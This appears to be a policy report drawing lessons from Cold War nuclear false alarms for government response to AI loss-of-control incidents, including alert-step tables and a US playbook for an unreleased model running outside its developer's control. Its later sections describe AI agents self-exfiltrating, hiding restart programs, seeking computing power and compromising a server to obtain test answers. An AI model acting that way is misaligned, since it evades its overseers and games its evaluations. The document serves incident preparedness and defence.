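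### The false attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario entered the live warning system at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Screens there showed a mass Soviet missile attack, and the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in three countries. Officers at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, an emergency telephone meeting one level below the conference that brings in the president. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

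Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have been tracking them showed none. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes, according to a memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, enclosed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's own assessment.

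Brown also wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. But *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs, and *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) mentions alert actions by bomber and missile forces. Both accounts could be true if crews got ready for an order they never received.

NORAD had been testing software on its operational computers, and the simulated attack moved onto the regular display. Investigators never established why. After four months of work, NORAD's commander reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure or say whether a person or a computer had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). The usual account, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, is therefore too simple. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but was refused the money.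 After the incident, the Air Force built a separate test facility for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

Soviet leaders probably learned of the alarm from American newspapers. On 14 November Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States took 20 days to reply and called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought this wording was gratuitously insulting and that the Soviets had good reason to worry. He was right, and officials should have a better reply ready in case they accidentally frighten a rival.

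### The faulty chip of June 1980

The next false warnings came from a safeguard, the test messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC's display showed two missiles at 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC had ordered its crews to start their engines. Six minutes after the first signal, the display showed 2,020 missiles. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's display started showing 200, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed.

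Officers doubted the warning because satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts had different numbers (Hart and Goldwater, 1980, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*). The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But Pacific Command's procedure was to launch its airborne command post whenever such a conference met, so the aircraft took off even though officers had already judged the warning false. The aircraft stayed up for several hours. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false signal, and SAC's alert ended a minute later.

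On 6 June the false signals returned, despite a software change meant to catch them, and SAC's crews started their engines again. That alert lasted 17 minutes.

Robert Gates, a former White House aide, later wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, learned in a 3 a.m. phone call that 250 missiles were incoming, and in a second call that there were 2,200. A minute before he planned to phone President Carter, he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but the hour and the rising numbers fit 3 June 1980 better.

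The military routinely had to assess strange signals. Hart and Goldwater's figures add up to 3,850 low-level conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, about seven a day. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to the conference that includes the president. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June, and that starting the engines was prudent because bombers have only minutes to escape an attack. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be true, because forces can move too early without anyone being about to launch a missile.

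### The Soviet alarms of autumn 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite signalled a missile launch in the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov ran the centre that had to check such warnings before forwarding them, though the system may also have sent them to the General Staff automatically. He decided within minutes that the alarm was false. Petrov had learned to expect a massive first strike, not five missiles, and ground radars showed no attack, according to Russia Matters. He also told RFE/RL that he had "a funny feeling" in his gut.

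Forden and colleagues think the satellite detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Its designers had pointed it across the edge of the Earth, at a low angle, to avoid such reflections. But near the autumn equinox, the Sun and the American missile fields could line up with the satellite so that clouds reflected sunlight into its view. Podvig adds that the satellites had gone on duty in 1982 with software problems and frequent malfunctions. The Soviet Union later used a satellite with a different viewing angle as a check.

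Nobody knows what the General Staff would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack. He believed investigators tried to make him a scapegoat, and his superiors later reprimanded him over paperwork.

In November 1983, NATO held an exercise, Able Archer 83, to practise its procedures for using nuclear weapons. The exercise included new procedures for releasing the weapons, and some participants accidentally called bomber flights nuclear "strikes". According to the National Security Archive, these details matched signs of a coming attack that the KGB had told its officers to look for. A Soviet air army prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) recounts that Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence chief in Europe, chose not to escalate in response. The exercise ended a few days later.

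How close this came to war is still disputed. An American intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In 1990 a presidential advisory board decided that the United States might have put relations on "a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). Soviet records published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior officials feared a Western first strike "to varying degrees". Those fears don't mean that they were close to ordering an attack, but Perroots had good reason to ask afterwards what would have happened if he had recommended an alert.

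### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the notice never reached the officers on duty at the warning system, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

On the radars, the rocket looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. It was heading away from Russia, but a missile on that path could have been meant to blind the radars with nuclear explosions before a larger attack. Even one missile was therefore alarming in 1995, although a small number had reassured Petrov in 1983.

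A Russian expert quoted by the Nuclear Museum explained that the duty officers had no time to consult their superiors and did not want to be blamed for missing something, so they followed the instructions they had practised. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Satellites over the American missile fields showed no launches, and the Russians ended the alert after tracking the rocket for about ten minutes.

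Peter Pry, an American military adviser, wrote that no leader of a nuclear power had ever before opened the nuclear briefcase in earnest. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, rated the danger at "three out of 10" and suggested that officials might have staged the briefcase scene the next day. The Russian expert Vladimir Dvorkin saw no danger, according to BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026). PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* notes that Russia's military says the system worked as intended but has never disclosed the details. Forden and colleagues note that by 2000 so many of the satellites had failed that the rest could watch the missile fields for at most 17 hours a day. If a similar rocket had appeared on radar then, there might have been no satellite data to check the warning against.

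### Two theories of accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that occasional serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways operators don't expect or can't see (complexity) and where one failure spreads before anyone can step in (tight coupling). Sagan applied this to nuclear weapons and added that safeguards can themselves cause accidents. In October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, the alarm was miswired and gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

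High-reliability theorists, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley, studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have few accidents considering the risks they run. They attribute this record to constant training, overlapping checks, attention to small errors and deference to expertise, meaning that in an emergency the person who knows most about the problem decides, whatever their rank.

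| Event | What supports Perrow and Sagan | What supports the high-reliability theorists |
|---|---|---|
| U-2 flight, 1962 | A routine flight and an alert combined to send up fighters with nuclear missiles | The American pilots did not fire |
| Alert of 1973 | A repair set off the alarm at a bomber base | A duty officer recalled the crews |
| November 1979 | A simulated attack reached the live displays | Officers found contradictory evidence within a minute |
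| June 1980 | A line check produced the false warning, and a conference launched an aircraft | Trained staff noticed that the numbers made no sense |
| September 1983 | A viewing angle chosen to prevent false alarms probably caused one | Petrov used his judgement |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | The advance notice got lost | A second type of sensor showed no attack |

The table supports Perrow and Sagan on how accidents begin, and the high-reliability theorists on how people stop them. It is harder to say which theory better predicts the future. If each of the seven cases above, including the 1962 missile test but not Able Archer, had carried a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster in all seven would have been 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent. The actual risks were probably much lower in most cases, but the absence of a disaster does not prove that they were.

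The evidence on whether the military learns from false warnings is also mixed. On 28 October 1962, according to Sagan, a test tape helped to convince radar operators in New Jersey that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida. In 1979, NORAD was still running tests on live equipment. But after 1980 it changed the format of its line checks and began to monitor its outgoing messages. Warning failures continued but did not trigger alerts, according to the analyst Bruce Blair.

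Deference to expertise requires superiors who will accept an expert's judgement. On 3 October 1979, a radar indicated that a missile was about to land off Oregon. The rules called for a conference with the defence secretary. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes how the duty officers considered calling one but held off. The object turned out to be an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Officers who expect punishment for a wrong guess are more likely to pass every alarm to their superiors, as the Russians did in 1995.

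### What carries over to an AI incident

The best protection in these cases was a second sensor that worked on a different principle, such as a radar to check an infrared satellite. A second sensor would also help in an AI incident, but only if the two sources are independent. If two sensors each falsely report an attack on one day in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both will do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if one AI tool interprets the data from both and wrongly reports an attack on one day in 10,000, the sensors will appear to officers to confirm a false attack about once in 27 years. An intruder who had compromised the tool could create that false agreement at will.

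During the false missile warnings of June 1980, the sensors were working, and the fault was in the equipment that passed on NORAD's results. Officers could tell because SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors. A command that uses AI to summarise its warnings should keep a similar direct feed and staff who can still read it.

Experience would be less helpful in an AI incident, because Petrov and the officers at NORAD had a clear idea of what a real attack should look like, but nobody has comparable knowledge of AI agents in military networks. Agents seeking computing power might disable a radar station's computers and leave the missiles alone, or cause several unrelated failures at once. An officer could dismiss this as a glitch or take it for a clever new kind of attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real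 Thing* observes that scepticism came more easily in 1979 because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm. A government that already suspected a rival of attacking its power grid would be less sceptical.

Decision time might be shorter too. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and the officers in 1979 needed six to eight minutes to reject a false warning. Agents could do a great deal in that time. Their speed is a reason to hurry containment but not retaliation. A government loses little by waiting an hour to move its bombers if nobody is about to attack them, whereas an hour's delay in closing a network could allow serious damage. The exception is an intrusion that is disabling the military's warning or command systems, because leaders may fear losing the ability to respond at all.

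Most steps in a conventional alert would not affect the AI system. A bomber on a runway, for example, would neither stop nor deter an agent running on a rented server. Restricting access to military networks could stop the agent from spreading, and the American armed forces have a separate scale for such measures, the Cyberspace Protection Condition. Officials should be able to raise that level without raising DEFCON.

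The rival could see the bombers, though, and might have AI agents in its own networks. Its officers would then be dealing with failing computers while American forces got ready for war. Reporters raised a similar danger in 1980, when they asked whether Soviet duty officers might respond to an American false alert with their own alert. A Pentagon official could only answer that he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's.

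Governments still have some reason to raise the alert, because a hostile state might take advantage of the confusion and forces that stay in their barracks are easier to destroy. These risks justify protective measures, especially quiet ones, but they are a weak reason to display force before anyone knows whether a state is involved.

### Deciding which alert steps can wait

Before an incident, military staff can sort their alert steps by what a rival would see and how quickly they could undo each one. A first version might look like this.

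| Step | Would a rival see it? | Can it be reversed? | When to take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare warnings with direct sensor data | No | Nothing to reverse | At once |
| Restrict access to military networks | Probably not | Yes, though it may slow communications | At once |
| Call senior officers to their posts | Perhaps | Yes | At once |
| Suspend exercises and missile tests | Yes, and it may reassure them | Yes | At once, with an announcement |
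| Start bomber engines | Perhaps | Within minutes | When independent sensors indicate an attack |
| Launch an airborne command post | Yes | Within hours | After contact |
| Move bombers or send submarines to sea | Yes | Over hours or days | After contact |
| Fly more spy planes near the rival | Yes | Staff can recall the planes, but not undo a border crossing | After contact |
| Load nuclear weapons onto aircraft | Perhaps | Slowly, with some risk of accidents | After contact, and only if the president specifically approves |

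"After contact" should mean that officials have sent a message and allowed a fixed time for a reply, perhaps 30 minutes, because rivals have left hotline calls unanswered. They could skip the wait if independent sensors showed a real attack. Officials should explain in the message which movements the rival is about to see, why they are happening and when they will end.

Some further rules follow from the accidents:

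1. Ask every command for a full list of what it does at each alert level, and of the flights, tests and exercises it will continue unless somebody cancels them. The 1962 missile test and U-2 flight would both have been on such a list.
2. Do not let a meeting move forces. Officers should be able to hold a conference about a warning without launching an aircraft.
3. Let leaders approve steps one at a time. An official who wants commanders at their desks should not have to accept nuclear weapons on fighters as part of the same package.
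4. Give each step an expiry time, so that forces stand down unless a named official renews it.
5. Send advance notices directly to the rival's duty officers as well as to its foreign ministry, and ask them to confirm receipt.
6. Protect officers who report in good faith that a warning is false, even if they turn out to be wrong. Otherwise the next person in Petrov's position will have good reason to pass the alarm upwards.

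## Writing the playbook in advance

Military staff can decide before an incident which alert steps to take immediately and which can wait. Civilian officials can do the same for the rest of the response by writing a playbook. US agencies have published advice for AI developers, and researchers have proposed several plans, but no agency has published a playbook for its own staff on handling an AI control incident. Drafting one might take a few weeks. Getting a dozen agencies and companies to accept their roles in it would take longer, which is the main reason to start early.

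### The seven parts of a playbook

A playbook is useful only if a tired duty officer can act on its wording. The table contrasts vague wording with wording somebody could follow.

| Part | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "A serious AI incident" | "A company reasonably believes that an agent has entered an outside system without permission" |
| Owner | "Relevant agencies will coordinate" | "The CISA duty officer, until the White House names someone else" |
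| Legal authority | "Under applicable law" | "The company's consent; if it refuses, a warrant" |
| Contacts | "The developer" | "Two named people who can each stop a model, on numbers that staff test monthly" |
| Actions approved beforehand | "Appropriate measures" | "Ask a cloud company to suspend any single account" |
| Decisions reserved for leaders | "Escalate as necessary" | "Only the secretary may ask for a whole data centre to go offline, and must answer within 30 minutes" |
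| Conditions for standing down | "When the situation is resolved" | "The developer has accounted for every copy, and an outsider has checked" |

A good trigger is an event that officials can confirm quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. Researchers who study a model for months can use these, but officials in an emergency could disagree for hours about whether a model had schemed. They could agree much more easily that someone or something had made an unexplained copy of its weights. The indicators could prompt closer monitoring, and a specific event could start the plan. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for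 when such an incident should set off an emergency response. Officials can set a low threshold if the plan starts with a few phone calls, because a false alarm would then do little harm.

Legal authority is the part of a playbook that drafters are most tempted to skip, and it can lapse after they finish. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from companies for national defence, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. But the act's authorisation lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it a month later, according to the think tank CNAS in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025). A playbook that relied on section 705 would have stopped working that day. An expected power may also arrive late. CISA's rule on reporting cyber incidents was still waiting for White House review in November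 2026, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). For each authority, the plan therefore needs a date for a lawyer to recheck it and a fallback in case it has lapsed.

American oil-spill law is a good model for the playbook's contact list. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress required tanker and oil-facility operators to name a "qualified individual" with full authority to start a clean-up. An AI developer's equivalent would be someone who can stop a model without anyone else's approval. Staff need to test the phone numbers on the list because officials leave and even agencies change. By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the national cyber director left a month later.

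Drafters can sort actions into approved and reserved by asking what staff can isolate without breaking production and what harm doing nothing could cause. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, recommends asking both questions about any AI system. People tend to forget the second because waiting doesn't feel like a decision. Each reserved decision also needs a deputy, a time limit and a default in case nobody answers. The right default depends on the system. If the minister can't be reached, cutting off a test laboratory is fine, but a hospital's booking system should probably stay connected.

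Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that officials who lift containment before removing the threat are back where they started. It is hard to know when to stand down, because a quiet period can be weak evidence that the threat is gone. If a hidden copy of a model connects to the internet at random, on average once every *T* days, the chance of seeing nothing for *t* days is e^(−*t*/*T*). The chance of three quiet days is therefore 5 per cent if the copy connects daily on average, but 65 per cent if it connects weekly. Officials would need to wait 21 days to bring the chance for the weekly case down to 5 per cent.

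Gruetzemacher describes a case in which waiting would not help, because the model has left behind a small program that reads the news and restarts the model once governments relax. The playbook should therefore require positive evidence, such as fixed flaws, changed credentials and a search for the weights, as well as silence.

### What the published plans cover

The nearest thing to an official playbook is the list of ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. They follow an incident through five stages:

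- **Prepare:** build technical controls (1) and get staff and the organisation ready (2).
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity (3) and make sure the monitors themselves work and are secure (4).
- **Respond:** collect and analyse evidence (5) and shut down the unwanted activity (6).
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work (7).
- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties (8), notify the government (9) and inform the public (10).

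Several of these practices would have helped OpenAI in July. Under practice 1, developers should limit communication between agents to intended channels, which would have ruled out the agents' message board. They should also watch for ways that agents could copy a model's weights, write a policy that sets a response for each defined scenario, and use software to enforce it automatically. Practice 7 might have delayed the tests that OpenAI restarted two days after it found a compromised server. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies also want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

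NSA (2026) "strongly encourages" organisations to adopt the practices, but no law requires it. The practices are weak as a government plan mainly because they are advice to companies. A developer that follows practice 9 will notify the government, but the official who receives the notice has no matching list of steps. The agencies also left a common severity score for future work. In November NIST published the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 attendees. NIST's list of future work includes updating the standard federal guide to cyber incident response.

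CISA already has an AI playbook, but it covers a narrower subject. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes guidance on how AI companies can voluntarily share cybersecurity information with the agency and its partners. As CISA (2025) explained when it released the playbook, the sharing processes can protect organisations only if those organisations adopt them. The playbook helps get a warning to Washington, but it doesn't settle who would then stop a model.

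Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published a loss-of-control playbook by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025). It distinguishes three degrees of severity: "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but can be contained; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and could mean human extinction. The July attack would be a deviation. Most of the playbook's advice is about prevention, and it calls for organisations to decide where they will use an AI system, what it can access and what it may do without permission. It also recommends emergency response plans, but as one item in a longer list.

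Somani and colleagues spend more time on the emergency itself, and warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to contain a capable system. They want governments to agree on a definition of loss of control, and they want developers to write and rehearse escalation protocols. Each group would know what to prepare, but a duty officer would still have no protocol to follow.

CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) goes furthest in assigning work within the US government. The NSC and the White House science office would run a working group on AI and national security, which would write contingency plans for particular scenarios. CISA would revise its existing incident playbooks with help from AI companies. CNAS also recommends a review after every incident and discussions with adversaries about how to respond in real time. It would make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and fund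 it at $59.2 million a year, up from $10–20 million in fiscal year 2025.

Gruetzemacher gives the most detail on containment and sorts the measures into three classes. Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre. Class 1 measures restrict larger parts of the infrastructure, such as whole cloud regions or networks. Class 2 measures shut down power and production over wide areas, which could endanger billions of people and would make sense only to prevent something worse. For accidents, he recommends "circuit breakers", automatic stops that are quick to reset, like a halt in stock trading. If the AI system is working against its operators, the measures should escalate and stay in force until somebody has verified that the threat is gone.

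The distinction is useful once officials know which kind of incident they have, but in the first hours they usually won't. OpenAI's agents could have looked adversarial in July, although they were only trying to get test answers. A playbook could start with quick, reversible measures in both cases and require a person to approve the reset. Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves out detection, verification and geopolitics, and argues that a response should still work when detection and verification work poorly. That seems optimistic for the mildest measures, since nobody can isolate the right data centre without knowing which one it is.

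### General plans, named scenarios or capabilities

American emergency managers favour "all-hazards" planning, in which one base plan covers tasks that nearly every disaster requires, such as warning the public and housing responders. Shorter annexes cover specific hazards, such as floods and chemical leaks. Responders know the base plan well because they use it often. But if nobody writes an annex for AI incidents, they won't know which company to call.

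Planning for named scenarios gives responders something concrete to prepare for. Wasil and colleagues organised their 2024 study around three: an AI system that escapes control, a foreign actor that steals a model's weights, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to make biological weapons. Working through a scenario exposes gaps quickly because planners have to say who does what next. But the real event may differ from every scenario, or officials may choose scenarios that reflect their fears at the time. For example, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios that the US government adopted in the mid-2000s involved terrorism.

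Governments often decide which scenarios deserve attention by using a risk register, which ranks threats by likelihood and impact. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) argues that this method fails for advanced AI because nobody can estimate the likelihoods. Experts' forecasts of when AI capabilities will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an estimated likelihood below one in 100,000 years. The British government also classes AI as a chronic risk, like a slow social change, rather than as a possible cause of a sudden emergency.

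The two-year limit and the "chronic" label are probably more important than the likelihood floor, because Mengesha and colleagues cite forecasts that put some AI disasters well above it. Their best example is influenza, which topped Britain's register from 2008 to 2020. Preparations for it did not anticipate a virus that spreads through people without symptoms. They say this made the response to COVID-19 ineffective, which is a little too strong, because hospitals did use masks and other protective equipment from the influenza stockpile. That still supports their wider argument, since the stockpile was useful even though the scenario was wrong.

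In capability-based planning, officials imagine many different emergencies, ask what the government would have to be able to do in each, and invest in the abilities that keep coming up. Defence planners have worked this way for decades. In 2026 Britain assessed 23 national response capabilities, but Mengesha and colleagues found that no government had seriously applied the method to AI.

### A pilot study with 13 capabilities

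Mengesha and colleagues tried writing a playbook in advance in the summer of 2026 for four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class, they chose three yes-or-no features and wrote a scenario for each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the features were whether a few actors or many had the technology, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had repeatedly improved itself. This design implies 32 scenarios, although the paper elsewhere gives totals of 28 and 29. Stating the features openly lets readers see what the list of scenarios might have missed.

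They define a capability as an action that a government can apply to a target, such as containing a deployed model. They listed 65 and had time to rate 13, each at most twice. For each scenario they asked:

1. Does the situation call for this capability?
2. Could a competent government improvise it in time?
3. Would the response fail without it because nothing could replace it?
4. How much would it help, on a three-point scale?
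5. How much harm would it do to others, on a three-point scale?

Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, while biological scenarios required few. Mengesha and colleagues judged that a government could improvise only one of the 13 in most situations. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, against 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. The smaller gaps for biological attacks and cyberattacks make sense, because health and cyber agencies already exist.

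They then ranked the capabilities under several rules, to reflect how cautious and bolder governments might choose. Coordination helps in almost every scenario, so mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under most rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of the crisis. Usually somebody still has to stop the system, so under that rule mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed models qualified in 32 per cent.

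Mengesha and colleagues call these numbers illustrative and say they do not hold the results strongly. Members of the research team made the ratings, whereas a full study would use a large panel of experts. The figure of 12 out of 13 is therefore an example of what the method could find rather than a measurement. The team also left 52 capabilities unrated, so a full study could find more that are indispensable.

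If something like it were true, small improvements would achieve less than officials might hope. Suppose a response needs 12 capabilities and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of working. The chance that all 12 work is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. A government that had perfected six and neglected the rest would still fail. In practice, a partial response would often limit the damage, so the strict definition of "necessary" probably exaggerates how all-or-nothing the problem is.

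Capability planning also has gaps. Mengesha and colleagues gave every scenario equal weight to avoid predicting which was likelier, but they admit that their choice of scenarios still weights the results implicitly. They assess what a generic competent government would need, and a separate audit would have to establish what any real government has. The method also sets no triggers, so a duty officer could not use it to decide when to act.

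The three approaches suit different decisions. An all-hazards base plan can set roles, meeting times and how agencies record decisions. A capability study can guide what to buy, whom to train and which laws to ask for. Short playbooks for named scenarios are best for the first three days, when people need instructions. Writing several different playbooks, including one with no cyberattack, gives some protection against preparing for a single imagined event.

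### Fixed roles and flexible tasks

The Incident Command System is the most widely used base structure in the United States. It was a response to the California wildfires of 1970, which killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 buildings in 13 days. Fire departments that came to help used different words for the same equipment and radios that couldn't reach one another, and some supervisors had far too many people reporting to them. California and federal fire agencies designed the system over the following years. In 2003 President George W. Bush ordered federal agencies to adopt a national system based on it.

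The system defines roles in advance but not the specific tasks people will do. An incident commander sets objectives. Four sections handle operations, planning, logistics and finance, and the commander does any job that nobody else has filled. One person can therefore run the response to a small fire, and the same structure can expand to thousands of people. Each supervisor should have between three and seven subordinates. The planning section writes a new action plan for each period, often 12 hours, so tasks can change completely between shifts while everyone still knows whom to ask.

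The roles would transfer fairly well to an AI incident. Operations would contain the model, planning would track where copies might be, and logistics would find forensic staff and secure rooms. The safety officer, who can halt an unsafe action on the spot, would be especially valuable. The authority that protects firefighters from a collapsing roof at a building fire could be used here to stop a disconnection that was about to shut down a hospital's systems.

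Research supports using the system with people who have trained in it. A 2001 study of a large California fire department by Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts found that the system was less rigid than it looks on a chart. Commanders added and removed parts of the structure as a fire changed, and sometimes let people with more relevant expertise make decisions regardless of rank. Firefighters could improvise because they knew the standard procedures and one another's jobs.

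Other studies found clearer limits. In 2006, Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre published a study of federal search-and-rescue teams in nine disasters. They found that the system worked best when responders belonged to one community, the demands were routine for them, and few new groups had formed on the spot. Donald Moynihan later found in case studies that trust between organisations affected results even where the formal hierarchy was clear.

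An AI incident would meet few of those conditions. Engineers at a developer and a cloud company would do most of the containment, and they may never have heard of an operations section. A commander normally directs the crews on the scene, but a federal coordination group has no authority even over its own members. Joint training before an incident would help. In the meantime, a playbook can put a developer's engineer beside the operations chief, give the jobs plain names, and let the person who understands the model have the final say on technical questions, regardless of rank.

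### A one-page playbook for a model outside its developer's control

Mengesha and colleagues say that missing powers would quickly become apparent if an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers. Suppose a cloud company finds a customer using a stolen credit card to rent dozens of advanced chips. The machines hold a very large AI model, which its developer recognises as one it has never released. Nobody knows whether a thief copied the model there or the model copied itself.

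The "self-exfiltration window" is Gruetzemacher's term for the period when a capable system has recently escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. Acting in the first hour is therefore far more useful than acting on the third day. The playbook below is for the United States, and its final column shows whether officials could compel each step in early December 2026 under existing federal law.

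The playbook takes effect when a developer or cloud company reasonably believes that an unreleased model is running on computers its developer does not control, even if the cause is unknown.

**Owner:** the CISA duty officer.

The playbook would list contact details for two people at each major developer who can stop a model, two at each major cloud company who can isolate a machine, and the duty officers of CAISI, the FBI and the NSC staff.

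| When | Step | Who does it | Authority | Can officials compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 1. Open a log and call the other duty officers | CISA | PPD-41 | Not needed |
| First hour | 2. Phone the developer, get digital fingerprints of the model's files and ask who can stop it | CISA, with a CAISI engineer | Developer's consent | **No legal power** |
| First hour | 3. Disconnect the rented machines from the network but leave them switched on | Cloud company, at CISA's request | Its contract with the customer | **No legal power** |
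| First hour | 4. Preserve the account's records | Cloud company, at the FBI's request | Stored Communications Act | Yes, for 90 days, renewable |
| First hour | 5. Pause all other agents that use the model | Developer, at CISA's request | Developer's consent | **No legal power** |
| First day | 6. Send the fingerprints to other cloud companies and have them search for copies | CISA | The companies' consent | **No legal power** |
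| First day | 7. Copy and examine the machines' memory and disks | FBI, with CAISI | Search warrant | Only with probable cause to suspect a crime |
| First day | 8. Warn organisations that the model has contacted | CISA | Its duty to share cyber warnings | Not needed |
| First day | 9. Get the developer's test records and its assessment of what the model can do | CAISI | Developer's consent | **No legal power**, unless Congress has renewed section 705 |
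| First day | 10. Ask governments that host copies to preserve evidence and stop the machines | State and Justice Departments | Diplomacy and the Budapest Convention on cybercrime | Preservation only, in criminal cases; **no legal power** to stop machines abroad |
| First three days | 11. Form a coordination group and set new objectives every 12 hours | NSC staff | PPD-41 | Not needed |
| First three days | 12. Remove copies from hacked computers whose owners do not respond | FBI | Warrant for remote access | Only in a criminal investigation |
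| First three days | 13. Shut down machines if the company running them refuses | Nobody at present | The AI Kill Switch Act, if it passes, might cover the developer | **No legal power** |
| First three days | 14. Keep similar tests paused until the developer has fixed the cause | CAISI, with an outside evaluator | Developer's consent | **No legal power** |
| First three days | 15. Publish what happened and what other companies should look for | CISA and the developer | CISA's duty to share cyber warnings | Not needed |

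The playbook reserves some decisions for leaders. The homeland security secretary decides whether to ask for a whole data centre to go offline, after hearing which essential services use it. The secretary and the attorney general must both approve any plan to watch the model for up to two hours before stopping it. The president decides whether to blame a foreign state or change the military alert. If a leader does not answer within 30 minutes, a named deputy decides, and the approved steps continue in the meantime.

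Before the emergency ends, the developer explains how the model got out and accounts for every known copy. Staff close the flaws and change the credentials the model used. Cloud companies search twice, and an outside evaluator checks the evidence. A named official then ends the emergency in writing, and companies keep watching for 21 days after the last sign of activity.

Seven of the 15 steps have no usable legal power behind them, including three of the five in the first hour. For three others, that power exists only in a criminal case. For example, investigators could reasonably suspect theft on the first day and get a warrant. If they then learned that the model had copied itself and that no person had committed a crime, the next warrant would be harder to justify, although the copies would be just as dangerous. In 2021 the FBI used a warrant to remove malicious software from hundreds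 of American computers running Microsoft Exchange, but everyone agreed that criminals or spies had put it there.

The president does have one very broad power under the Communications Act, which is to close communications facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of war. Using it against one cloud account would be absurd, and it is doubtful that it covers data centres.

Most companies would probably cooperate with the voluntary steps. A cloud company wouldn't want to keep a customer who used a stolen card, and a developer would want its model back. Agencies are less likely to get prompt consent when the developer disputes that the model is dangerous, when its lawyers want a day to think, or when the machines belong to a small company abroad. Agencies could reduce the delay from lawyers by asking each major developer and cloud company to sign a letter now agreeing to steps 2, 3, 5 and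 6. The letter wouldn't bind a company determined to refuse, but it would let an engineer act at night without waiting for the general counsel's approval.

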